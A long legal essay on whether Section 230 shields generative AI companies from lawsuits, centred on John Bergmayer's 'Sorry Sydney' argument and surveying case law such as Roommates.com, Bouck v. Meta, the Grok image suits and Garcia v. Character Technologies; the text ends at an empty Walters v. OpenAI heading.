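# John Bergmayer on AI liability and Section 230

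## John Bergmayer, Public Knowledge and what Section 230 says

John Bergmayer is the legal director of Public Knowledge, a public-interest group in Washington that works on technology and communications policy. In his early 2023 essay "Sorry Sydney", he argued that Section 230 does not cover what generative AI produces. Section 230 is the 1996 US law under which courts do not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, that if the law does cover such output, a person falsely accused of a crime by a chatbot may be unable to sue the company that provides it.

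Bergmayer came to the subject through telecommunications law. He studied law at the University of Colorado and interned at Public Knowledge in the summer of 2007, as Bergmayer (2007) wrote on the group's blog. In a letter about that summer, he described two filings with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. One largely supported a proposal from electronics makers to let their devices use two-way cable services such as video on demand. The other opposed NBC Universal's request that the FCC make internet providers act against applications that allow copyright infringement. Writing for Public Knowledge and about a dozen other groups, Bergmayer argued that the FCC had no jurisdiction to do this, and that network filters would be bad policy and would fail technically. Section 230 also concerns how far a company is responsible for other people's material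 that it carries.

Public Knowledge hired Bergmayer as a staff attorney in the year he graduated, 2008 at the earliest, to work on issues including cable set-top boxes and broadband policy. He was a senior staff attorney by about 2013, according to *John Bergmayer*, a speaker page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. He later became senior counsel, according to TVNewsCheck's *Public Knowledge Names Chris Lewis CEO*. In July 2019 the group made him legal director, a post he still held in 2026. Public Knowledge lists his fields as telecommunications, media, internet and intellectual property, so he writes about AI as a communications lawyer.

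### Public Knowledge and its funders

Axios' *Chris Lewis named CEO of Public Knowledge in D.C* (2019) describes the group as a leading progressive voice on media and technology policy, especially broadband, antitrust and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). Public Knowledge's *Mission Statement* commits the group to freedom of expression, an open internet, and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. Its staff argue before courts and policymakers, publish white papers and hold events. The group aims to protect consumer rights and also to oppose policies that would slow technology, and these two aims can conflict when applied to AI. It has called for a digital regulator, a federal agency with expert staff and continuing authority over digital platforms and AI.

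Charitable foundations provide most of Public Knowledge's funding. Companies and individuals give the rest, and Public Knowledge accepts no more than 10 percent of its annual budget from any one corporation. Among the named donors for 2024, the Ford Foundation and Democracy Fund each gave at least $300,000. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Netflix and the Knight Foundation each gave at least $100,000, and AT&T, T-Mobile and TikTok each gave at least $50,000. In April 2025 the Ford Foundation approved a $900,000 grant for general support that runs until March 2027.

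Readers may fairly wonder how much influence such gifts bring. The limit applies to each company, not to the technology industry as a whole. But the donors Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offer generative AI and would gain from the Section 230 protection that Bergmayer says they lack, so their money is unlikely to explain his view.

In an explainer of the law, Public Knowledge says that simply repealing Section 230 would be a mistake. It criticises both those who treat the law as a general bar to regulating platforms and those who would repeal it without understanding the consequences. A lawyer can hold that position and still think the law does not cover chatbots, but has to argue this from the words of the statute.

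### The words of the statute

Section 230 began as a bill that Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in 1995. Congress put its language into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, according to *Section 230* (2019), a one-page guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A later guide, EFF's *Section 230* (2025), explains the principle that people are responsible for their own statements online, but generally not for those of others.

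The central sentence, subsection (c)(1), is 26 words long. It forbids courts to treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". A defendant who wants this protection must show three things, which Ryan (2024) discusses in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* before turning to AI.

First, the defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service. This is essentially any service that lets many people reach a server, and the Congressional Research Service gives Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples. Under the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, the term also covers makers of certain software tools, including tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Few online businesses fall outside the definition. Because the sentence also covers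 users, someone who passes on another person's post can claim the protection too.

Next, the lawsuit must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information. Courts read this requirement broadly, according to Brookings' *A primer on Section 230 and Trump's executive order*, and in practice ask whether the plaintiff is holding the defendant responsible for third-party content. A suit against a website over a user's post clearly meets the requirement. Section 230 would not protect the same company if its delivery van hit a cyclist, because the injury has nothing to do with publishing.

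Finally, the information must have come from another information content provider. The U.S. Code's *47 USCS § 230* defines that term broadly to include anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that people receive online. Because of the words "in part", a single piece of information can have several providers, so a company that helped to create it cannot gain Section 230's protection just by showing that someone else did most of the work.

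For example, suppose a customer falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant served spoiled chicken and put three diners in hospital. The owner sues the site for defamation, which is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Defamation is part of tort law, the mostly state-made law that lets injured people sue those who wrongfully harmed them. The site runs an interactive computer service, the suit treats it as the publisher of the review, and the customer wrote the review, so Section 230 blocks the suit against the site, though the owner can still sue the customer.

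Now suppose an employee of the site, not a customer, wrote the same review because the restaurant's page looked bare. The restaurant loses just as much business. The site still runs an interactive computer service, and the owner is still suing it as a publisher. But the information came from the site itself, so Section 230 does not apply and the suit can go forward.

Even if Section 230 does not block a suit, the plaintiff must still prove the underlying claim, as the Congressional Research Service stresses. Here the owner would have to satisfy every requirement of defamation law. A service may also have a defence under the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, another briefing for Congress, judge that this defence might defeat some claims over other people's speech but is probably narrower than Section 230. Section 230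 also has an exception for intellectual property claims, among others, so a copyright suit can proceed even where somebody else supplied the material.

### Material contribution and Roommates.com

Most real disputes fall somewhere between the customer's review and the employee's. A review site designs the form customers fill in, decides which reviews come first and may shorten long ones. If any such help made the site responsible "in part" for a review, hardly any service would keep its protection. A number of courts have therefore settled on a material contribution test, under which a service loses Section 230 protection if it materially contributed to whatever allegedly makes the content unlawful. Helping someone produce or tidy the content is not enough by itself.

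The best-known application is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2008. Roommates.com helped people to find someone to share a home with, and the plaintiffs alleged that it broke the laws against housing discrimination. The court did not give one answer for the whole website. According to the Congressional Research Service, it looked separately at different features:

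| Feature of the site | What it did | Did Section 230 protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open text field | Let users describe in their own words what they wanted in a roommate | Yes, even if some descriptions helped others to discriminate |
| Search and email systems | Limited the listings a subscriber could see by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children | No |

Any discrimination in the text field came from the users, who could write anything or leave it blank. But Roommates.com itself built the search and email systems to sort by sex, sexual orientation and children, and the plaintiffs said that sorting was illegal. The court suggested that websites may offer "neutral tools" for posting content as long as the tools do not materially contribute to the illegality. Roommates.com lost protection for its search and email software, and this did not require anyone at the company to write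 a discriminatory sentence.

Two other appeals court decisions in the same briefing show that the amount of editing is a poor guide to whether a company is protected. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that Google's results for his name wrongly suggested that he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had removed spaces and changed the font in text it took from elsewhere, but the court found Google protected because those changes had not contributed to the alleged defamation. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website sold telephone records that it had obtained from others. The court denied it protection because it had "contributed mightily to the unlawful conduct" by paying researchers to acquire confidential records, intending to disclose them in breach of federal law.

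Courts have extended similar reasoning to recommendations. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that Facebook does not create or develop posts when its algorithms match them to users on "objective factors applicable to any content". Critics understandably object to the phrase "neutral tools". Almost any algorithm is neutral in the sense that it applies one procedure to everything, and that alone does not show who made the result.

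### What the protection is worth in court

In the *Roommates.com* opinion, Judge Alex Kozinski also wrote that close cases should be resolved in favour of websites, which would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" because a clever lawyer can nearly always argue that a site somehow encouraged a user's wrongdoing. On this view, Section 230 is valuable largely because it ends lawsuits early, before the cost of defending them forces a small service to settle or delete lawful posts.

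The Ninth Circuit weakened that benefit in August 2026, when a three-judge panel held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. If a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case under Section 230, the company can no longer appeal immediately and must first go through the litigation. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), reports that more than 3,000 suits against Meta, TikTok and other companies can now proceed, and accuses the panel of disregarding the court's own earlier rulings. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, is most worried about services with less money than Meta, which may remove users' speech to avoid the cost of litigation.

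Masnick and Cope both favour a strong Section 230, and their alarm needs some qualification. A trial judge who accepts the defence can still dismiss a case at the outset, and the three requirements have not changed. But when it is unclear whether Section 230 applies, a company in the Ninth Circuit may now have to defend a whole lawsuit before an appeals court decides the question. This matters for generative AI because it is one of the law's most uncertain applications.

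### Where generative AI does not fit

A chatbot provider can meet the first two requirements with little difficulty. It gives many users access to a server, and a person who sues over a false sentence in the chatbot's output is usually treating the provider as the publisher of that sentence. The requirement that the information come from another information content provider is harder to meet. Section 230 developed around services that carried what their users wrote. Cistulli (2026) observes in *Generative AI Meets Section 230* that when AI creates its own content, it blurs the line between a passive host and an active publisher.

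Several parties contribute to a chatbot's answer. The user writes the prompt, and small changes in wording can alter the result. Other people wrote the training text, from which the model learned statistical patterns. The AI company chose that text, built the model and runs it. The model then generates a reply, which can differ each time a user enters the same prompt and can contain claims that appear nowhere in the training text.

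Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a restaurant is good, and it replies that the restaurant served spoiled chicken and put three diners in hospital. Neither a customer nor an employee of the AI company wrote that. Section 230 protects the company only if the sentence counts as information from someone else and the company is not even partly responsible for creating or developing it.

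## Why Bergmayer says Section 230 does not cover AI output

Bergmayer's answer is that Section 230 would not protect the company. He explained why in Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney*, an essay whose title refers to the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He wrote it after the Supreme Court heard argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, and probably before the Court ruled that May, because he mentions the argument but not the ruling. Bergmayer also thinks that AI companies should not have a liability shield, meaning a rule that blocks lawsuits which ordinary law would allow. A reader could disagree with him about that and still accept his reading of the existing law. He does not number his premises, but there are four:

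1. Section 230 protects the activity of publishing other people's information. It does not protect publishers as a class in everything they do.
2. A language model generates new information and does not merely publish or republish what other people wrote.
3. Even if the authors of the training text, the AI company and the user all helped to create the output, the company is responsible for it "in part", so Section 230 does not apply.
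4. A company that takes facts from other people's content and puts them into content of its own does not keep Section 230's protection for them.

### Publishing is an activity

For Bergmayer, publishing includes hosting users' posts, removing some, and organising and recommending the rest, but not selling products. An online marketplace that sells a dangerous product has no Section 230 protection for the sale, even if an outside seller wrote the listing.

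Public Knowledge had made this point about publishing in more detail in its brief to the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez*. The plaintiffs wanted to hold Google liable for terrorist content on YouTube, and argued that a website loses Section 230 protection when its algorithms arrange and display what users post. Bergmayer argues that this is wrong because recommending a video is part of publishing it. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the question of AI at the oral argument, but the Court sent the case back to a lower court without interpreting Section 230.

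The brief commits Bergmayer to a fairly broad view of Section 230's protection. He cannot argue that a chatbot company loses that protection simply because it uses an algorithm, since YouTube uses one too. He has to show that generating a sentence differs from choosing which of other people's sentences to display.

The premise about publishing does not establish that. It matters more when the complaint is about an unsafe product. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of the case law, found that courts have mostly handled suits over conversational AI under product liability, negligence and defamation law, often without discussing Section 230.

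### Generating and republishing

Bergmayer's central claim is that language models produce new content. He writes that their output transforms the training text so thoroughly that it seems disingenuous to call an AI company merely a publisher of what others wrote.

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, took the opposite view in March 2023 in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. Miers argued that ChatGPT works much like a search engine, taking a user's request and returning text composed entirely of information that other people put on the web. Courts had already protected search engines for similar work in *O'Kroley*, the case about Google's search snippets, and in *Obado v. Magedson*. The *Obado* court applied Section 230 even to search terms that the engine suggested automatically, because the suggestions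 showed only that other websites and users had connected the plaintiff's name with those terms.

The precedents support a narrower claim than Miers needed. In both cases the damaging words came from someone else, and the software selected or reformatted them. The law professor Eugene Volokh makes this distinction in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. A search snippet quotes a website, but a chatbot can produce an accusation from text that doesn't contain it. Volokh accepts that a model chooses each word using patterns in other people's writing. But people also learn their words from others, and someone who assembled a defamatory post by copying each word from a different web page would still be responsible for it.

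Mike Masnick, who found Miers convincing, raised a harder problem in Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. He asked where anyone could draw a line between Google scanning websites and producing a summary in response to a search, and an AI company scraping websites and its model producing an answer in response to a prompt.

Volokh compares the meaning of the output with the meaning of its source. A company may still be immune if its program accurately restates or summarises existing material in different words, but not if the program adds new meaning, such as a damaging claim that is not in the source. This is compatible with Bergmayer's position that Section 230 does not require a service to present other people's content in full or verbatim. A court can apply Volokh's rule fairly easily to a search summary that links to its sources. It will have more trouble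 with a chatbot that answers from its training alone, because it may be impossible to show where a claim came from.

In February 2026, EFF took a middle position in its short guide *Generative AI and Section 230*. The guide says Section 230 applies if an AI tool "simply aggregates existing information", even if that information is defamatory, because someone had already published it elsewhere. It says the company has no protection if the tool fabricates harmful content. EFF would leave courts to decide case by case when output blends the user's input with the AI's. EFF and Bergmayer agree about fabrication, but EFF expressly says Section 230 covers some AI answers, while Bergmayer says it "does not protect generative AI in general".

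### The user's share

Miers soon wrote, in a comment under the Techdirt article, that a stronger argument than the one about remixed content was that the user who writes the prompt creates the content. ChatGPT produces nothing until someone asks it to. Miers compared its prompt box to the protected text field on Roommates.com, because OpenAI does not ask for unlawful prompts and tries to block them.

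Bergmayer's premise about co-creators is a good answer to this, because the company can also be a provider of the output even if the user is one. The comparison with Roommates.com is also weak, because the site's text field displayed what users typed, whereas most of the words in a chatbot's answer were not typed by the user.

Bergmayer concludes that a company loses protection because it helped create the output, but he does not show that the company contributed to what makes the output unlawful, as the material contribution test requires. Volokh fills this gap by arguing that a program that assembles a false accusation word by word contributes to what makes the text defamatory. With that addition, the argument succeeds for invented accusations, but it does not show that all AI output falls outside Section 230.

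Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, also thinks it does not cover invented accusations. In an interview with McCarty Carino (2023), *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*, Cox said there was "no question that the computer is creating some original content". McCarty Carino asked about ChatGPT's invented accusation that a named law professor had sexually harassed a student, for which it cited a Washington Post article as evidence. Cox replied that Section 230 clearly would not protect it. Wyden has taken the same position on generative AI. Courts interpret the words Congress enacted and need not follow what two of its members said 27 years later, but it is hard to claim that Cox and Wyden meant the law to cover chatbots.

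Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed position. Miers told Reason, in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that chatbots express their developers' own editorial framing, so their providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of the output and fall outside Section 230. Miers still finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

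### Facts taken from other people's content

Bergmayer argues that an AI company cannot excuse a false claim in its chatbot's answer by saying that the claim came from a website in the training data. If he watched conspiracy videos on YouTube and then made his own video repeating their defamatory claims, he would be liable for his video even though he had learned it all on YouTube. He concludes that the same is true of an AI company, because Section 230 protects users and services in the same way.

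A federal appeals court ruling supports him where the company's own processing introduces the error. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, which Villanueva (2026) discusses in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, the plaintiffs alleged that a company had introduced inaccuracies when it processed other people's public records. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar their claims.

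Bergmayer's example is less clear about accurate paraphrases. The person in it may have repeated the YouTube claims faithfully and would still be liable. But Volokh and EFF think a company may keep its protection when its AI accurately summarises a defamatory page. Volokh also notes that courts protect people who copy someone else's online text into their own blogs. Copying a falsehood and retelling it can therefore have different legal results, and a paraphrase resembles both. Bergmayer requires only that the information relate "in some way" to publishing actual user content, which does not settle how closely a paraphrase must follow the original.

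### Four test cases

Bergmayer says in general terms that Section 230 does not protect companies that deploy language models. He does not apply this view to particular kinds of answers, so readers can only infer his position on the harder cases.

If a chatbot quotes, word for word, a customer's review saying that a restaurant served spoiled chicken, the chatbot's operator is probably protected even on Bergmayer's premises, because he treats republishing as publishing. That protection may not extend to the chatbot's own statement that the review is true. Villanueva examines a similar situation on the social network X, where users ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, whether a viral video is real. X has a strong claim to protection for a video that a user posted, but Grok's answer may be separate information that the company itself provided.

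A search summary that adds an error is the easiest case for Bergmayer, because his premise about new information implies that Section 230 does not protect it. In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company alleges that Google's AI Overview, the AI summary shown with search results, showed potential customers a false claim that the state attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) reports that, according to the company, this claim appeared nowhere else on the internet, including in the sources the summary cited. If so, no other information content provider supplied it. Baughman is not neutral, because she represents another plaintiff suing Google over AI output.

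A Munich court held Google liable for a false AI Overview. It called the summary "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", as Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal. The court's reasoning resembles Bergmayer's, but it applied German law, so its judgment doesn't show how Section 230 applies.

The most difficult case for Bergmayer is a user who writes a false accusation and asks a chatbot to polish it. His remark that a service loses protection for content it helps to develop "in whole or in part" implies that the company is not protected. The material contribution test implies that it is protected if the chatbot only corrects the grammar, since the user supplied everything defamatory. Bergmayer mentions that ChatGPT once improved an awkward sentence of his, but he does not discuss a chatbot improving a defamatory one. On the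 most plausible reading of the law, the answer depends on what the chatbot adds. If the user writes that a restaurant served bad chicken and the chatbot adds that three diners went to hospital, the company has contributed a falsehood.

A federal court in California considered a similar issue in *Bouck v. Meta*, which The Volokh Conspiracy described in *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Scammers had advertised on Facebook and Instagram to lure people into buying nearly worthless Chinese shares, and the victims alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had written some of the false statements. The court pointed to an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool added new text promising steady weekly income from a "proven system". Chief Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced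 such language without the scammers' inspiration, but he wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

The fourth case has already reached the courts. On January 2, 2026, a South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next day she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and had posted the result publicly, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026). She says X refused to remove the image. Users could get such images by tagging Grok in a post and telling it how to edit a picture, and Grok would reply publicly with the edited version, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

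Bergmayer's premises imply that Section 230 does not protect xAI here. The woman supplied the photograph and, if the image was made in the usual way, another user supplied the instruction, but Grok generated the altered body she objects to. In Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026), law professor Ari Waldman similarly says that X would be immune if a third party had created the image, but immunity does not automatically apply when people use X's own AI tools.

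xAI's best reply would be that Grok is a neutral tool and that the user chose the unlawful purpose. That is a better argument here than in the case of an invented accusation, because the user asked for precisely the thing that did the harm. Still, *Roommates.com* protected a text field that added nothing of its own. The woman's complaint also alleges that xAI programmed Grok to meet requests for adult sexual content without restriction. If she can prove that, it will be harder for xAI to describe Grok as neutral.

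### What courts have decided

Baughman wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. In August, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey by another law firm, Crowell & Moring, said courts had still not resolved how Section 230 applies to AI tools that evaluate, transform or summarise content. Existing rulings deal mostly with advertising and moderation.

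*Bouck* is the most useful of them for Bergmayer, partly because of a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, which Seeborg decided on the same day in March 2026. Both cases concerned the same kind of share scam, but the *Suddeth* plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had helped to write them. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the *Suddeth* claims and let the *Bouck* claims continue. Bergmayer had drawn the same distinction between recommending and generating three years earlier. Goldman, a law professor, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover newly created output, as opposed to a verbatim copy of material from the user or the model's index.

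*Bouck* has limited authority because it is a trial court's decision, which other courts need not follow, and because Seeborg assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true. He found a factual dispute over whether Meta had materially contributed to the fraud but did not resolve it. *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision from the same federal district about scam advertisements, also depended on disputed facts.

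In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law displaced the plaintiffs' state-law claims. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 on the theory that Meta helped to create the false advertisements, but that theory also led to the dismissal. Meta had argued that if it did help to create them, the case was about its own false statements in connection with the sale of shares, which plaintiffs could not pursue under state law. In July another judge in the district found the claims in two similar cases against Meta barred for the same reason.

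A company that uses generative AI can still have Section 230 protection for some of what it does. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same federal district court held that a website could use the technology to moderate users' content and remain protected. This fits Bergmayer's account, because moderation is part of publishing.

Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a lawsuit over statements from its AI tools. The activist Robert Starbuck had sued because the statements falsely linked him to sexual assault and other crimes. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people, or actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case in July. A company confident of Section 230 protection would normally raise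 it early, so Google's choice is some evidence that its lawyers doubted the defence. However, the choice is not a concession, and the court did not rule on whether Section 230 applied.

The reported rulings in the suits against xAI do not decide the Section 230 question either. They mostly concern where the cases will proceed. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to delay the transfer of one woman's suit to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). The South Carolina woman's proposed class action, which now has four plaintiffs, remains in California, where a judge declined to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Three Tennessee teenagers filed another suit in California in March, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child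 sexual abuse material. Miller (2026) writes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that this suit could test Section 230.

xAI has meanwhile sued one of its own users, whom it accuses of making such material with Grok. It wants him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company, under a clause in its terms of service, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Like Miers's early argument, this puts responsibility on the person who wrote the prompt. But a contract that makes a user pay xAI's costs does not determine whether xAI is also responsible to the victims.

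An appeals court may not decide soon whether Section 230 covers AI output. The class action against xAI is in the Ninth Circuit, where the August 2026 ruling that Cope criticised would delay any Section 230 appeal by xAI.

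## Whether AI companies should be shielded from lawsuits and state laws

Congress could settle the matter sooner by giving AI companies a liability shield or expressly denying them one. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed denying them one, according to The Illusion of More's *AI, Search, & Section 230*. Bergmayer opposes a shield on policy grounds.

### Why Bergmayer wants ordinary liability

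When Bergmayer wrote "Sorry Sydney" for Public Knowledge, he thought companies were rushing language models to market despite well-known risks. The United States had no comprehensive law to regulate them, which left tort law as one of the few checks on reckless behaviour.

He also objects that a shield would leave people harmed by AI to bear the losses themselves. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a job applicant, who is then turned down. Ordinary law lets the applicant try to recover the loss from the company. With a shield, the applicant bears the loss while the company still earns money from the chatbot. New regulation would make tort law less necessary as a check on companies, but it might not compensate the applicant.

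Bergmayer thinks those who want to shield AI companies should have to justify it. Companies already have a general duty of care, and he thinks it should apply to new technologies by default. He supports Section 230 for social media because it promotes free expression and because some valuable services could not exist without it. In his view, nobody had shown that a shield for language models would have the same benefits.

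### Perault's case for temporary immunity

Matt Perault agrees with Bergmayer that Section 230 does not protect most chatbot output, but he thinks this is a problem. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, Perault (2023) predicted that companies facing long and costly lawsuits would sharply narrow what they offered. They might admit only vetted users, block lawful speech to be safe, or vary their products by state. Google and Microsoft could afford the lawyers, but many startups could not, so the industry would become more concentrated. Perault was then a professor at the University of North Carolina and now leads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

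Perault acknowledged that many people would welcome narrower deployment, and Bergmayer replied that he was one of them. He also accepted that large companies can bear litigation costs more easily, but said this is true of most tort claims. A national restaurant chain can probably afford to defend a food-poisoning suit more easily than a small restaurant, but nobody thinks small restaurants should therefore be less liable for poisoning customers.

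The analogy addresses the concern about small companies well, but the concern about lost speech less well. A restaurant can follow well-known hygiene rules and still serve the same menu, but a chatbot company does not know how to prevent every harmful answer. The surest way to reduce its risk is to refuse whole subjects, which also deprives users of lawful answers. Bergmayer could reply that negligence law requires only reasonable care. But a company may have to go through much of a lawsuit to prove that it took such care, and Perault objects to that expense.

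Bergmayer describes Perault as wanting to amend Section 230 to cover language models at least in part. Perault considered two amendments but thought both would protect companies too much. One would delete the words "in part" from the definition of an information content provider, and the other would exempt language models from that definition when they answer a query. He leaned towards a separate law instead, which would give AI companies narrow immunity for two years, with exceptions for cases such as active involvement in federal crimes. Companies could share data with researchers during that time, and publicly funded committees would audit the models.

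The two lawyers therefore agree more than their exchange suggests, since both would let evidence about benefits and harms shape the law. They disagree about who should bear the losses while that evidence accumulates. Perault's plan would leave some victims without compensation for two years. It might also produce less evidence of wrongdoing than lawsuits do, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents it would not share voluntarily.

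### Small developers and publishers

In May 2024, as Google began showing AI Overviews to US users by default, the Washington Post article *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it* quoted Bergmayer alongside Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank. Thierer wanted Congress to extend Section 230 to AI tools. Without that protection, he predicted, small AI firms and open-source developers "could be decimated as frivolous legal claims accumulate".

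Liability is a particular problem for open-source developers because they often give their software away and cannot control what others do with it. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Nover in *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI* that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. That would help a developer who only publishes a model. But Lemley added that the deployer may have a claim against the company that designed or trained the technology.

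In the same article, Bergmayer also raised the concern that AI answers could take visitors away from publishers and creators, many of whom need search traffic to survive, while relying on the same publishers for credible information. He said it might be "a really good outcome" if liability encouraged search engines to keep sending people to other websites.

Tort law is a clumsy way to achieve this. An accurate AI summary can take as many readers away from a newspaper as a false one, yet nobody can sue for defamation over the accurate one. The risk of lawsuits also hasn't stopped Google from answering more questions itself. The presenter of WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* described a redesigned search engine that "wants to just answer your question".

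Liability has a better chance of making the answers more accurate. Tests in 2026 found mistakes in about 10 percent of Google's AI Overviews, according to Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). Most were harmless, but one summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing Google in Ontario. If such suits force Google to make these errors very rare, its users and the people they search for will benefit.

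### What a plaintiff would have to prove

"Sorry Sydney" lists negligence, strict liability, nuisance and defamation as possible claims against AI companies. The list comes from Bing's chatbot, which Bergmayer asked to summarise the dangers of language models. He does not analyse the claims himself. Three of them matter most in practice, and each is hard to prove against an AI company for a different reason.

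| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused harm | Deciding what reasonable care means for a system that nobody can make free of errors |
| Strict product liability | A defective product caused harm, even if the company was careful | Persuading a court that software which produces words is a product |
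| Defamation | The company published a false and damaging statement of fact about the plaintiff, and was at fault | Proving fault, and that readers would take the output as fact |

Two rulings from May 2025 tested these claims in court.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional people and celebrities on the app Character.AI. He died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that he had become addicted to the app. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred her claims and that the app was not a product.

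In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. Judge Anne Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. Courts do not generally treat words or ideas as products, so Conway let Garcia pursue product liability over the app's design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over ideas expressed in the conversations.

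The negligence ruling comes close to Bergmayer's view that AI companies have the same general duty of care as everyone else. Garcia cited no authority for a special duty to her son based on the company's control over the app. But Conway found a duty under ordinary Florida law, because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk of harm that the defendants could control.

Eric Goldman, the law professor who discussed *Bouck*, thinks the line between design and content is illusory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His argument is more convincing for a character's human mannerisms, which consist largely of the words it produces, than for a missing age check, which a court can consider without reading any conversation.

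Goldman also objects to the ruling on Google. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google had supplied a component of the app, partly because the underlying model was allegedly invented and first built there. Goldman fears that any company offering a model for use in other people's products could become strictly liable for the harm those products cause. Companies might then stop letting outside developers build on their models, which would hurt the small firms Thierer worries about.

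*Garcia* also tested whether the First Amendment could protect AI companies where Section 230 does not. The defendants argued that the output was speech and that users had a right to receive it. Conway let them rely on their users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because they had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Goldman calls this plainly wrong, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) is also critical. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech group, says Conway gave the issue only a cursory analysis, even though the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades.

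The critics are probably right that a chatbot's sentences are speech. But this would not protect AI companies completely, since people can be liable for defamatory or fraudulent speech. The sentences' status as speech would matter most in cases like *Garcia*, where the plaintiff objects to a conversation that contained no false statement about anyone.

No higher court will resolve these questions in *Garcia*. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing on January 7, 2026 disclosed a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The outcome supports Bergmayer's claim that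 lawsuits can put pressure on AI companies, but it does not show that Garcia would have won at trial.

### Walters v. OpenAI

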